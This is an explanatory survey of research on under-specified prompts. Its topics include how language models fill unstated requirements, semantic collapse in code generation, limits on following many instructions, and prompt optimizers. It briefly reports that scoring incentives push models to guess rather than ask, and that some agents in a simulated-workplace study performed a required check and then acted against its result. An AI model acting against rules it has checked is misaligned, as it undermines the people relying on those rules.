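# Under-specified objectives in generative AI and the limits of prompt refinement

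## What it means to specify a task for a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or code in response to a request. The request, or prompt, is usually in ordinary language, which leaves things out. Someone who types "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" may mean the cities in Italy and France, or Venice, California and Paris, Texas, and has not said whether they will fly or drive. The example comes from Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues' *Specifications* (2024), a position paper by computer scientists, mostly at UC Berkeley.

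A request is under-specified when it omits something that matters, so that several incompatible outputs all fit it. People often make such requests of one another, and they usually work because the listener knows the speaker, knows the situation, or asks what was meant. A model has only the prompt and whatever general tendencies its training produced. A better prompt can supply some of the missing information, but how much depends on what is missing and on whether anyone can tell a right output from a wrong one.

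### From prompt to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a token that marks the end. This is sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. (Some setups always take the highest-scoring token instead, which makes the answer repeatable but not more likely to be the one the user had in mind.)

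The scores come from training. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, more carefully selected set, such as examples of instructions paired with good responses.

The sampling procedure produces a response even when the request is incomplete, because softmax yields probabilities for any prompt. A clarifying question is one possible response, and it appears only if training has made it likely.

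Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual incentives favor guessing. They focus on confident falsehoods, but the argument also applies to under-specified tasks. Suppose a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know" and a request for clarification. A model with probability p of guessing right earns p points on average by guessing and zero by asking, so guessing scores higher whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

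Developers also want models to do some guessing. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, asks for models that exercise good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Almost every request leaves something unspecified, so a model that stopped at every gap would be close to useless.

### Statement and solution

Stoica and colleagues split a task's specification into two parts. The statement specification describes what the task should accomplish, and the solution specification describes how to tell whether an output is correct. For someone building a radio, the circuit diagram is the statement specification, and the voltages to expect at various points in the circuit are the solution specification.

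A single sentence can sometimes specify both what to do and how to check the result. Given "Solve x³ − x = 0", anyone can check a proposed value by substituting it into the equation. The value 1 gives 0, so it is a solution, but 2 gives 6, so it is not. "Will AGI happen by 2027?" specifies neither. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and there is no clear way to grade a forecast of it. Waiting until 2027 would not fully solve this, because people could still disagree about whether a given system counted as AGI.

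The two parts can be clear or unclear independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Clear check | Unclear check |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear statement** | Sort a list of numbers | Name the longest river in the world |
| **Unclear statement** | Choose a password for a website that hides its rules | Write a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style |

Everyone understands the river question, but a person who needs to ask it probably cannot tell that "the Mississippi" is wrong, while a geographer could. How clear a task is therefore depends on who checks the answer, and Stoica and colleagues assume an average user throughout. A user who asks for the poem may not know what a good one looks like until they see it.

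The password case is unusual because the user has no description of what the site requires, yet the form accepts or rejects every attempt. Programming tasks can also be poorly described but easy to check. Stoica and colleagues discuss a request for a Java program that counts the word "The" in a file. The request doesn't specify whether "the" counts too. If the user attaches sample files with the correct totals, a machine can check any program against them, even though the request is as vague as before. The check is only as good as the files, though. If none of them contains a lowercase "the", a program that counts it and one that doesn't will both pass.

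Making a prompt more specific does not give the user a way to check the answer. The traveller can add "by car, from Venice, California to Paris, Texas" and still have no way to verify the travel time the model gives.

### The set of readings

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, give the idea a formal definition for programming tasks. A description d admits a set of feasible readings

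I(d) = {P₁, P₂, …}

and the program the user intended, P*, is one member of that set. The description is under-specified when the set holds more than one reading and the readings behave differently.

The possible readings of a request multiply quickly. If a user asks for a count of how often "The" appears in a text, it is unclear whether to include "the" and whether to include the first three letters of "Theory". These two yes-or-no questions produce four readings, and a competent programmer could defend any of them. Adding "make the comparison case-sensitive" rules out two. The ambiguity matters only if the user cares about the difference, however. A request for the fastest driving route may have two equally fast answers, and either will do, so having several acceptable outputs doesn't by itself mean that a request is under-specified.

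I(d) depends on the description, not on the model. A model may return the same reading in every sample even when the description allows others, which Richter and Papadakis call semantic collapse. Agreement among samples therefore does not show that the description has only one reading.

The definition also puts a ceiling on what a model can do with the prompt alone. Suppose many users send the identical text d, and a share πᵢ of them mean reading i. Let qᵢ be the probability that the model's output fits reading i. If no output fits two readings, the qᵢ add up to at most one, and the share of satisfied users is

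Σ πᵢ qᵢ ≤ max πᵢ

Suppose users ask for the flying time between Venice and Paris without saying which Venice or which Paris they mean. If four readings are equally common, no model can satisfy more than a quarter of the users by guessing, however capable it is, because they all sent the same prompt. If nine in ten mean the cities in Italy and France, a model that always assumes this satisfies nine in ten. To do better, a model must use information from outside the prompt or produce something other than a bare guess. Stoica and colleagues suggest that it ask which cities the user means, or state its assumptions ("the flying time between Venice, Italy and Paris, France") so that the user can correct them.

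Guessing what a user left unsaid appears to work well only when users resemble one another. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) reports an experiment in which models followed building instructions from two kinds of speaker. One speaker left out only what the context supplied, and three models filled those gaps as intended in 89 to 98 percent of cases. The other speaker meant the words literally, but the models still tended to choose the reading that was plausible in context, which was often wrong.

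In a closed puzzle, it is possible to count how much information is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem as a list of variables, some rules connecting them and a few known values. The problem is under-specified if more than one answer remains possible, and its degree k is the smallest number of unknowns whose values would always determine the answer. In the paper's animal-guessing example, the player knows only that the animal can swim, which leaves shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle. Learning whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers separates all four, so k is 3, although a player who asks about gills first and hears "yes" needs only one question. This method is hard to extend to ordinary requests because nobody has the list of variables. A person planning a trip or asking for a program often discovers what they failed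 to mention when they dislike the result.

Huang and colleagues treat ambiguity as separate from under-specification, while Richter and Papadakis count ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory descriptions all as under-specified. The broader definition fits the ceiling described above, which applies equally to an ambiguous description, such as a place name that could mean two different things, and an incomplete one, such as a journey with no vehicle specified.

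### Dijkstra, and underspecified training

Concerns about instructing machines in natural language long predate language models. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set them out in a short essay, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979). Advocates of programming in one's native tongue argued that it would shift work from people to machines. Dijkstra answered that communicating across an interface is also work, so changing the interface can increase the work on both sides rather than just shift it. He considered formal notation a privilege because anyone who follows its few simple rules avoids many kinds of nonsense that ordinary language allows. He thought the "naturalness" of our native tongues came down to the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

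In an earlier note against a programming language made to look like plain English, Dijkstra argued that a reader who checks a program and understands the problem but not programming will recognise the familiar words and probably be satisfied.

Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in natural language would be as hard to make as to use. Such machines now exist, and people who have never programmed use them daily, which counts against much of his prediction. His remark that natural language makes it easy to write nonsense without noticing has held up better. The request to count "The" looks complete, but comparing two programs written from it can reveal what it left unspecified.

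Machine-learning researchers encountered the same problem in how they train models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples of the same kind that the developers kept back from training. Similarly, a single equation with two unknowns, such as x + y = 10, has infinitely many solutions and provides no basis for choosing one.

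"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes a test of fifty image classifiers trained with the same data and procedure. Only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples, was different. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, average accuracy was 0.759 with a standard deviation of 0.001, so the fifty looked interchangeable. On pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 0.197 and the standard deviation rose to 0.024. In models that detect eye disease from retinal photographs, the seed also made little difference in the usual validation but mattered more when the images came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

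D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe the cause as a gap between the requirements builders have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. This description also applies to prompts. In the classifier experiment, the training data and the accuracy test were the whole specification, and all fifty models met it.

Prompts are easier to change than pipelines. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, observe that developers typically start with a short prompt and add a line when they notice something they dislike in an output. A requirement therefore stays out of the prompt if nobody happens to see an output that violates it.

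### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a travel assistant plans a week in China and never mentions visas. The prompt may have lacked an instruction to cover them, the model may have failed to follow that instruction, or it may have lacked information about the visa rules. The traveller sees the same itinerary in each case, but a change that fixes one cause may not fix another.

Researchers can test whether missing information caused a failure by supplying it and running the task again. When Huang and colleagues did this with their logic puzzles, the models answered correctly, so the earlier errors came from incomplete information and not from weak reasoning. In a comparable control in the building experiment, every model scored above 95 percent when given complete instructions.

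Separating a model that ignores an instruction from one that lacks the ability takes a different design. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave models the same multiple-choice question twice, once with an instruction to choose the correct option and once with an instruction to choose an incorrect one. They then looked only at questions the model had answered correctly the first time, and measured how often it gave the correct option again when told not to:

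failure rate = P(correct under the reversed instruction | correct under the standard instruction)

The condition after the bar excludes failures caused by inability. The smallest model tested, with 0.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), ignored the reversal on 71 to 96 percent of the questions that met this condition, depending on the dataset. The largest, with 27 billion, did so on roughly 0.5 to 4 percent. But on one set of arithmetic problems, where the reversed instruction was to return twice the answer, the largest model gave the ordinary answer more often than a model a third of its size. All the models came from one family and the instructions were short and blunt, so the results provide little evidence about how models handle an instruction buried in a long prompt.

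A model's lack of ability is easiest to see when the request has only one reading. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for the lead author's birthday, but only if it knew the date. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Rewording the question would not have given the model the correct date. The model also did not follow the "if you know" condition, so one output can contain two of the failures.

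### Three remedies

The most direct remedy for an under-specified task is to change the prompt. A person can add the missing detail, the model can ask for it, or a program called a prompt optimizer can try many versions and keep those that score best on a chosen measure. The effect of the change depends on what was missing. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps), found that a missing or ambiguous goal mostly kept agents from finishing. Gaps in the context made them spend more effort. Gaps in the constraints let them finish while breaking the rules, which is the hardest problem for a user to notice. Models can also ask for too much or too little clarification. In *LHAW* (2026), among trials where the agent asked questions, GPT-5.2 asked for needless clarification in 38 percent, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31 percent.

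Another remedy is to fine-tune the model, for instance on the texts or tasks of one field, which yields a domain-tuned model. This can add abilities the general model lacked and make the model better at following instructions. It can also fill gaps that a whole profession fills in the same way. For example, a soldier told to report at 11:00 knows that this means the morning. Fine-tuning therefore helps the model pick the reading that most people in the field intend, but it cannot reveal that a particular user intends a different one.

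The remaining remedy is to add a checker, which is anything that accepts or rejects an output, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a person, or another model. Each time the checker rejects an output, ideally with a reason, the model revises it, until an output passes or the budget runs out. An exact checker accepts only outputs that meet the stated specification, which generally must be formal, meaning written in a mathematical language that software can check. Most checkers are weaker and accept some incorrect outputs.

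A checker can push a model past the ceiling only if it contains information that the prompt lacked, as the password form does. Stoica and colleagues describe a common shortcut in which a model writes both the program and the tests from the same description, and developers take agreement between them as a good sign. This relies on the assumption that the program and the tests are unlikely to have matching errors that let the program pass. That seems reasonable for slips in the code, but much less so when the description has several readings, because a model that misreads it while writing the program may well misread it the same way while writing the tests.

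## Product prompts with unstated requirements

A developer who builds a product on a language model usually writes one prompt, which the model applies to requests from many people. Someone chatting with a model can reject a bad answer and try again, but the developer doesn't see most of the answers, so a gap in the prompt can affect customers for a long time before anyone reports it.

Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University illustrate this with a trip-advisor product. Its prompt tells the model to give personal recommendations in a friendly, casual tone, avoid bookings and clarify ambiguous preferences. It doesn't mention visas, weather warnings or follow-up questions. When a user asks for a seven-day trip to China in July, the model may include all of these or none, and either response complies with the prompt.

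### Sixty requirements, stated half the time

Yang and colleagues published an experiment in July 2026 that measures how models handle such gaps. It covers three tasks: travel advice, product descriptions for an online shop, and explanations of code for learners. The researchers assembled 20 plausible requirements for each task. GPT-4o extracted some from prompts already in use, generated others, and proposed more after analysing the mistakes of smaller models. Three people per task then picked the requirements they considered important, and the researchers kept every requirement that at least one person picked.

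Of the 60 requirements, 36 apply to every output, including a minimum length for a product description. The other 24 are conditional. For example, a weather warning matters only if the weather could disrupt the trip. Developers seem to overlook conditional requirements, since these made up only 3 of the 21 requirements taken from existing prompts.

Each requirement has its own validator, which accepts or rejects an output. Some validators are short programs that check simple requirements, such as a character count. For requirements that need judgment, such as cultural sensitivity, one model wrote a step-by-step evaluation plan and another (GPT-4.1-mini) applied it. A person reviewed 1,095 of the models' verdicts and agreed with 95.6 percent of them on average.

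To see what stating a requirement changes, the researchers rotated the requirements through the prompts. Picture the 20 requirements for one task arranged in a circle, in random order. One prompt states numbers 1 to 10, the next states 2 to 11, and so on around the circle. This gives 20 prompts of equal complexity, and each requirement appears in ten of them and is missing from the other ten. The effect of stating requirement r is then

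effect(r) = average accuracy on r when stated − average accuracy on r when unstated

where accuracy is the share of outputs that pass r's validator. Because the design compares each requirement with itself, the unstated group cannot do worse merely because it contains harder requirements.

### What models fill in by default

Yang and colleagues compared GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini. Average accuracy fell by 22.6 percent when a requirement was unstated, and by 93.1 percent in the worst case. But in 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement with at least 98 percent accuracy.

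The models were best at guessing format. They met 70.7 percent of the unstated format requirements almost every time, probably because developers train them to produce things such as summaries and tidy layouts whatever the task. For conditional requirements, the figure was only 22.9 percent. This probably understates the difficulty, because a validator automatically passes an output when the condition doesn't apply. For example, a plan for a domestic holiday meets the visa requirement without mentioning visas.

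Developers also specify things that models do anyway. The models almost always met 65.2 percent of the requirements taken from existing prompts, even when the test prompt left them out. The figure was 21.5 percent for requirements that researchers identified by analysing errors, partly because this method selects for things models get wrong.

The 41.1 percent figure depends on which requirements are on the list, so it is not a general property of language models. It fell to 25.1 percent when Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with health advice and lesson plans.

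A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement under one prompt may also miss it under another. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts averaged 8.9 percent for unstated requirements, more than twice the figure for stated ones. Interference between requirements could explain part of this variation, but when the researchers removed the requirements that interfere with each other, the figure fell to 0.8 percent for stated requirements and stayed above 7 percent for unstated ones. For example, whether the trip advisor gave safety guidelines for solo travellers depended heavily on which other requirements were in the prompt, even though none of them conflicted with giving those guidelines.

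Model updates cause similar problems. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Most updates had little effect or helped, but 5.9 percent of unstated requirements lost more than 20 percent in accuracy, almost double the rate for stated ones. GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48 percent less likely than its May version to write product descriptions that were easy to skim. A developer who tests only what the prompt states would miss such a decline, and may not have chosen the update.

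These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably meet more unstated requirements by default. The reasoning model, o3-mini, already met somewhat more than Llama did. But this doesn't remove the instability, because a new default that suits most products can break one that relied on the old default.

### The cost of stating everything

Putting every requirement in the prompt can make models follow them less reliably than when each is stated alone. Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. When a prompt stated a single requirement, the models met it 98.7 percent of the time on average. When it stated 19 together, average accuracy fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama.

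Conflicts between requirements explain part of the drop. In about 11 percent of pairs, stating one requirement lowered accuracy on the other by more than 5 percent. For instance, a code explanation that must suit a beginner has less room to cover error handling and software dependencies. Other losses had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's accuracy on "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3 percent in the longer prompts, and Yang and colleagues attribute such losses to a limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

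An average of 85 percent also sounds better than it is for a customer who needs every requirement met. If failures were independent, the chance of meeting all 19 would be the product of the individual rates, which can be no higher than

0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.05

or about one output in twenty. Even at 98.7 percent each, about a fifth of outputs would fail somewhere. Real failures tend to cluster to some degree, so this is a rough guide.

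Models have since become much better at following long lists of simple instructions. In 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* asked models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words, and the best model included 68 percent of them when given all 500. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, describes a May 2026 rerun in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. GPT-5.5 included about 99 percent of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. It still missed around 50 words on the longest list, even though including a given word is one of the easiest instructions to follow.

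Results are much worse when missing a single rule counts as failure. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, mostly words to include or avoid, plus a few on length and structure. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8 percent of essays with 10 rules, 75 percent with 20 and 23.8 percent with 40. With 80 rules, it never followed them all, and the other four models did so rarely or never. Success rates fell sharply whether the rules were presented as a bulleted list, a table or plain prose.

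Models reach their limit much sooner when the rules are harder. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on up to 12 constraints at a time, such as avoiding a particular letter or writing an exact number of sentences. GPT-5.5 did best, but it met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve models fell below half at three or fewer. The constraints are more artificial than those in most products, and some models scored lower because they hit the output limit. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth to second when it was allowed longer responses.

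Researchers disagree about why models do worse with longer lists of instructions. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that tension between instructions is an important factor, and built a tool that scores how much the instructions in a prompt conflict. Vasileva removed combinations that were impossible to satisfy, and performance still collapsed. Failures on different constraints within a response were nearly independent, so the small chances of failing each one add up. The two explanations are compatible. Rewriting a prompt can remove a conflict, but reducing accumulated errors requires a more reliable model or fewer instructions.

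Asking the model to plan before writing did not help in Vasileva's tests. A round of self-correction, or keeping the best of five attempts, raised the limit by only one or two constraints.

Agents also still have difficulty following workplace rules. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Chen (2026) placed agents in simulated companies with handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best of 30 model configurations met every grading criterion in 36.2 percent of trials. Some agents performed a required check and then acted against its result, a failure that a more detailed handbook would not have prevented.

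### Choosing what to state

If models meet many requirements unprompted and struggle with long lists, a good prompt might state only the requirements they would otherwise miss. Yang and colleagues tested this by building two prompt optimizers and comparing them with two standard ones.

Of the two standard optimizers, OpenAI's rewrites a prompt without running it. COPRO has a model propose new versions, runs each on sample inputs and keeps the one that scores best. In this test, COPRO's scores came from a model that rated each output from 1 to 10 for how well it followed the prompt, which doesn't show which requirement failed.

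COPRO-R keeps COPRO's search but replaces the overall rating with the average pass rate across the separate validators, including those for requirements the prompt leaves out. The resulting prompts ordered requirements more logically, merged related ones and sometimes dropped a few.

The Bayesian optimizer leaves the wording alone and decides which requirements to state. It represents a prompt as a row of switches, r = (r₁, …, rₙ), where rᵢ is 1 if the prompt states requirement i and 0 if it does not. It then looks for

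r* = arg max f(r)

where f(r) is the average accuracy across all the requirements, stated or not. Nineteen switches have 524,288 possible settings, far too many to try. The optimizer therefore divides the settings it has tried into better and worse groups, estimates which choices are typical of the better group, and picks its next setting accordingly.

All the optimizers started from prompts with 19 requirements, written for Llama 3.3 70B. The optimizers that ran the prompts could each try nine versions. The table gives accuracy in percent and average prompt length in tokens.

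| Prompt | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 80.3 | 83.5 | 315 |
| OpenAI's optimizer | 77.4 | 79.8 | 84.5 | 887 |
| COPRO | 80.4 | 78.5 | 86.8 | 264 |
| COPRO-R | 84.2 | 81.1 | 91.3 | 279 |
| Bayesian | 77.3 | 81.0 | 92.2 | 168 |

COPRO-R gained 5.8 percentage points on average and the Bayesian optimizer 3.8, while cutting the prompt almost in half. The standard optimizers gained less and made the travel prompts slightly worse. The two new optimizers improved travel advice, but by less than a point, which is small compared with the variation between prompts. Most of their benefit came from the other two tasks.

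Scoring requirements separately also costs more per attempt. Yang and colleagues gave ordinary COPRO, which uses a cruder score, the same budget of about $5 per run on the code task. It could try 60 versions instead of 9 and finished only 0.2 percent behind COPRO-R, though it took 2.8 times as long. Separate scores seem to make each attempt more informative, but on this task a longer search nearly made up the difference. The comparison did not include GEPA or MIPROv2, two other prompt optimizers.

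The prompts in the table are synthetic lists of requirements, so the researchers also tested a real prompt, a set of 25 coding guidelines shared by users of the programming tool Cursor. COPRO-R raised accuracy from 44.1 to 53.5 percent. The Bayesian optimizer reached 47.4 percent with a prompt less than a third as long as the original. OpenAI's optimizer did better than the Bayesian one here, at 50.4 percent, but its prompt was much longer.

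The same validators guided the new optimizers and graded the final prompts, though on different inputs, so an optimizer may have learned to satisfy a validator's quirks. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found one such quirk in model-based judges in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*: judges are more lenient about a rule when it is part of a larger set. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that a reply about giving a child melatonin broke a rule on regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the full set. Checking requirements one at a time, as Yang and colleagues did, avoids this particular inconsistency.

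The new optimizers can restore a missing visa reminder only if someone has already put visas on the list of requirements.

### Why prompt writers leave things out

Yang and colleagues work out how many outputs a developer has to read to notice a missing requirement. Let a be the share of inputs to which a requirement applies, b the chance that the model violates it on such an input, and c the chance that the developer notices. To discover the requirement with probability p, the developer has to read about

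N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − abc)

outputs. Suppose a fifth of users need visa advice, the model omits it half the time, and the developer always notices. A 95 percent chance of discovering the problem then takes 29 outputs. If the developer notices only half the omissions, which seems plausible because a missing sentence leaves nothing on the page to catch the eye, it takes 59. The developer would have to repeat the work after every change to the prompt or the model.

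Reading more outputs helps only if the developer knows what a good one would contain. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that needing to know this is a distinctive difficulty of working with language models. A calculator's buttons show the user what it can do, but a prompt box accepts anything, so the user has to imagine both the task and the result before typing. The "gulf of envisioning" is the distance between the user's initial intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model needs to produce a good output.

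*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2024) describes the difficulty of turning an intention into an effective prompt, which it calls the gulf of envisioning, and divides it into three gaps. People may not know what the model can do (the capability gap), how to instruct it (the instruction gap), or what output to expect (the intentionality gap). The paper's example is the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor". A fuller version explains that Taylor is the writer's best friend and is retiring, and asks for about five minutes, some humour and a mention of golf. The writer already knows about the friendship and the retirement, but may not have thought about length until a toast comes back too short. The framework draws on cognitive science, and the paper doesn't measure how often each gap causes trouble. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the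 gulf as a challenge for designers to overcome.

Seeing outputs can also change what people want. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. They built a tool that helps people write criteria for grading a model's outputs, and noticed that people need criteria to grade outputs, but also work out their criteria by grading. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen. Even a careful developer in this position can't write a complete list in advance, and validators built from an early list may enforce standards the developer no longer holds.

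When the requirements are already settled, people can learn to state more of them. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized experiment with 30 people with little prompting experience. Participants saw a working application, such as a trip advisor or a game of Connect4, and wrote a prompt to reproduce it. Their score was the average of the share of the application's requirements that the prompt described correctly and the share of its features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt.

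Half the participants then had 40 minutes of training in requirement-oriented prompt engineering (ROPE). They described an application's requirements to a chatbot, which compared their description with an expert list and pointed out gaps and errors. If someone wrote only that keys should move the pieces in Tetris, the system might generate a game in which pieces could move upward. The other half watched a standard tutorial on prompting and practised with ChatGPT.

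The ROPE group's average score rose by 19.1 percentage points, from 21.9 to 40.9 percent, while the control group's rose by 0.7 points. After the training, ROPE participants left out an average of 3.2 requirements each, down from 5.6, although the number they stated wrongly rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. Prompts that omitted more requirements produced clearly worse outputs, but the number of wrongly stated requirements had almost no relationship with output quality.

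Ma and colleagues also ran the prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular optimizer that rewrites a prompt without testing it. This raised the control group's gain to 7.3 points, still well below the ROPE group's gain without the optimizer. The optimizer could add common features, such as a message for a tied game. But 51 prompts lacked the unusual requirement to cross out the winning cells, and it added that requirement to none of them. It also introduced errors. Four of the five people who asked for a list labelled A, B, C got a numbered one instead.

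The training still helped with a newer model. When the researchers ran the same prompts on o3-mini, the ROPE group's gain grew to 23 points, while the control group's was only 2. The better model carried out more of what participants had written, which helped those who had written more.

The study was small, and the trained participants still averaged only 41 percent. They also had an easier job than most developers, because they could see the finished application and the chatbot had an expert's list to check against. Someone designing a new product has neither, and may not realize that winning cells should be crossed out until they have played a game that doesn't do this.

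## Code written from ambiguous descriptions

MBPP is a widely used set of short Python exercises for testing models that write code. Task 294 is to write a function that returns the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. If the list contains "pear", 4 and 5.5, a programmer could reasonably return 5.5, the largest number. When Richter and Papadakis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 this task repeatedly, its programs always returned the largest number. But in the exercise's own tests, the correct answer is the largest integer, which would be 4 for this list.

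The description allows both readings, so one might expect repeated sampling to produce both. A developer could then recognise a vague description by the variety of programs it yields. Code is a good place to test this because software can run two programs on the same inputs and compare the results, which is much harder to do with two travel plans.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that checks whether a description is ambiguous by sampling several programs from it and running them all on a set of generated inputs. If the outputs differ, the tool treats the description as ambiguous, and a model compares the programs and writes clarifying questions. If the outputs match, the tool treats the description as clear and returns one of the programs.

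In a test on 427 MBPP tasks, the tool flagged 140 as ambiguous, and ten people answered its questions. With their answers, GPT-4 solved 80.8 percent of the tasks, up from 71.0 percent. However, the participants could see test cases showing the expected outputs, so they had an easier job than a user who hasn't yet decided what should happen in every case.

Vague descriptions produce more disagreement between programs. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,304 coding tasks to make them ambiguous. For example, a list "filtered by" a threshold could keep the items above it or below it. On one set of tasks, the share of program pairs with different test results rose from 14 to 28 percent for GPT-4 and from 6 to 22 percent for Qwen-2.5-Coder. More than 70 percent of the pairs still agreed. The models are fairly old; the newest in the study dates from January 2025.

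There is also a mathematical reason to take disagreement seriously, which Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) set out in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*. Let E be the probability that a sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input, and let I be the probability that two sampled programs give different outputs on it. Two programs can differ only if at least one of them is wrong, and each is wrong with probability E, so

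I ≤ 2E

Any disagreement therefore means that the model makes errors on the task. But the programs can also all be wrong in the same way, in which case I is 0 and E is 1.

Valentin and colleagues sampled ten programs per task from each of 16 models. When a model made errors on a task, its programs disagreed with each other 69 percent of the time on MBPP and 66 percent of the time on HumanEval, a similar set of exercises. In the remaining cases, about a third, the programs agreed but were wrong. Agreement was still weak evidence of correctness, since the average error on MBPP was 19 percent when the programs agreed and 30 percent overall.

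### Measuring semantic collapse

Richter and Papadakis looked at how often tasks with vague descriptions semantically collapse. Their procedure samples one program at a time, runs it on a fixed set of test inputs, and groups it with any earlier program that gave the same outputs. It stops as soon as a second group appears. If the first k programs (ten by default) all fall into one group, the task counts as semantically collapsed.

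Collapse is harmful only when the shared reading differs from the one the user intended, and the user can't tell whether it does by looking at the samples. Suppose one user of task 294 wants the largest number and another wants the largest integer. Both get ten programs that return the largest number, so only the first has a working program. To find out whether the programs are right, each user needs an outside check, such as a test.

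Ten programs might also agree by luck. Suppose a new program has a probability greater than ε of behaving differently from the group. The chance that k independent samples all fall into the group is then less than (1 − ε)ᵏ. Keeping this chance below δ requires

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the calculation is

−2.996 / −0.01005 ≈ 298.1

or about 300 samples. If all of them agree, a developer can be 95 percent confident that other behaviors make up at most 1 percent of what the model would write. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten samples per task. By the same formula, ten agreeing samples only rule out other behaviors with a combined probability above about 26 percent.

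Even 300 samples won't reveal a reading that the model never produces.

### How often models collapse

The main experiment used modified MBPP tasks from *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Akli and colleagues, 2025). Each task has an ambiguous version, an incomplete one that leaves out at least one requirement, and a contradictory one. Richter and Papadakis sampled programs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, and used the original tests to define the intended behavior.

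As expected, programs written from under-specified descriptions were less consistent on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, inconsistency (the chance that two programs give different outputs on a random test input) was 2.79 times as high for these descriptions as for the originals.

Despite this average, the programs did not vary at all on many tasks. With ten samples, between 50 and 73 percent of the under-specified MBPP tasks collapsed in this way, depending on the model and the type of rewriting. Between 23 and 55 percent collapsed onto a wrong reading. This harmful collapse also affected at least a tenth of the original MBPP tasks, which researchers generally assume are well specified. Task 294 is one of several that Richter and Papadakis identified by hand as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

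Generating more programs did little to recover the intended reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 44.0 percent of the ambiguous tasks with a single program. Its pass@25, the probability that at least one of 25 programs passes all the tests, was 52.1 percent, compared with 85.2 percent for the original descriptions. A developer could therefore expect to find no correct program among 25 attempts for nearly half the ambiguous tasks.

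A higher temperature helps somewhat. Temperature divides the model's token scores before softmax turns them into probabilities, so a higher value makes unlikely tokens more common. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced GPT-4.1-mini's harmful collapse on the original MBPP tasks from 15.1 to 10.3 percent, at no extra cost. Valentin and colleagues found that with GPT-4o, the same change made programs disagree on 81 percent of faulty MBPP tasks, up from 54 percent.

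The 23 to 55 percent range probably overstates the problem for ordinary requests, because the descriptions were deliberately rewritten. A contradictory description can explicitly require something the tests reject, and if all the programs follow that instruction, the result counts as a harmful collapse. With GPT-4.1-mini, the rate was 50 percent for contradictory descriptions and 23 percent for ambiguous ones.

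Harmful collapse also includes shared mistakes unrelated to ambiguity. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-competition problems, 18 to 32 percent of the original tasks collapsed harmfully, largely because the problems are hard, and making the descriptions vaguer did not increase the rate. MBPP provides better evidence about ambiguity because the same easy exercises collapsed harmfully up to 5.5 times as often after rewriting.

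The three models date from 2025. More capable models should make fewer coding mistakes, but they still can't tell from the description of task 294 that its author wanted an integer.

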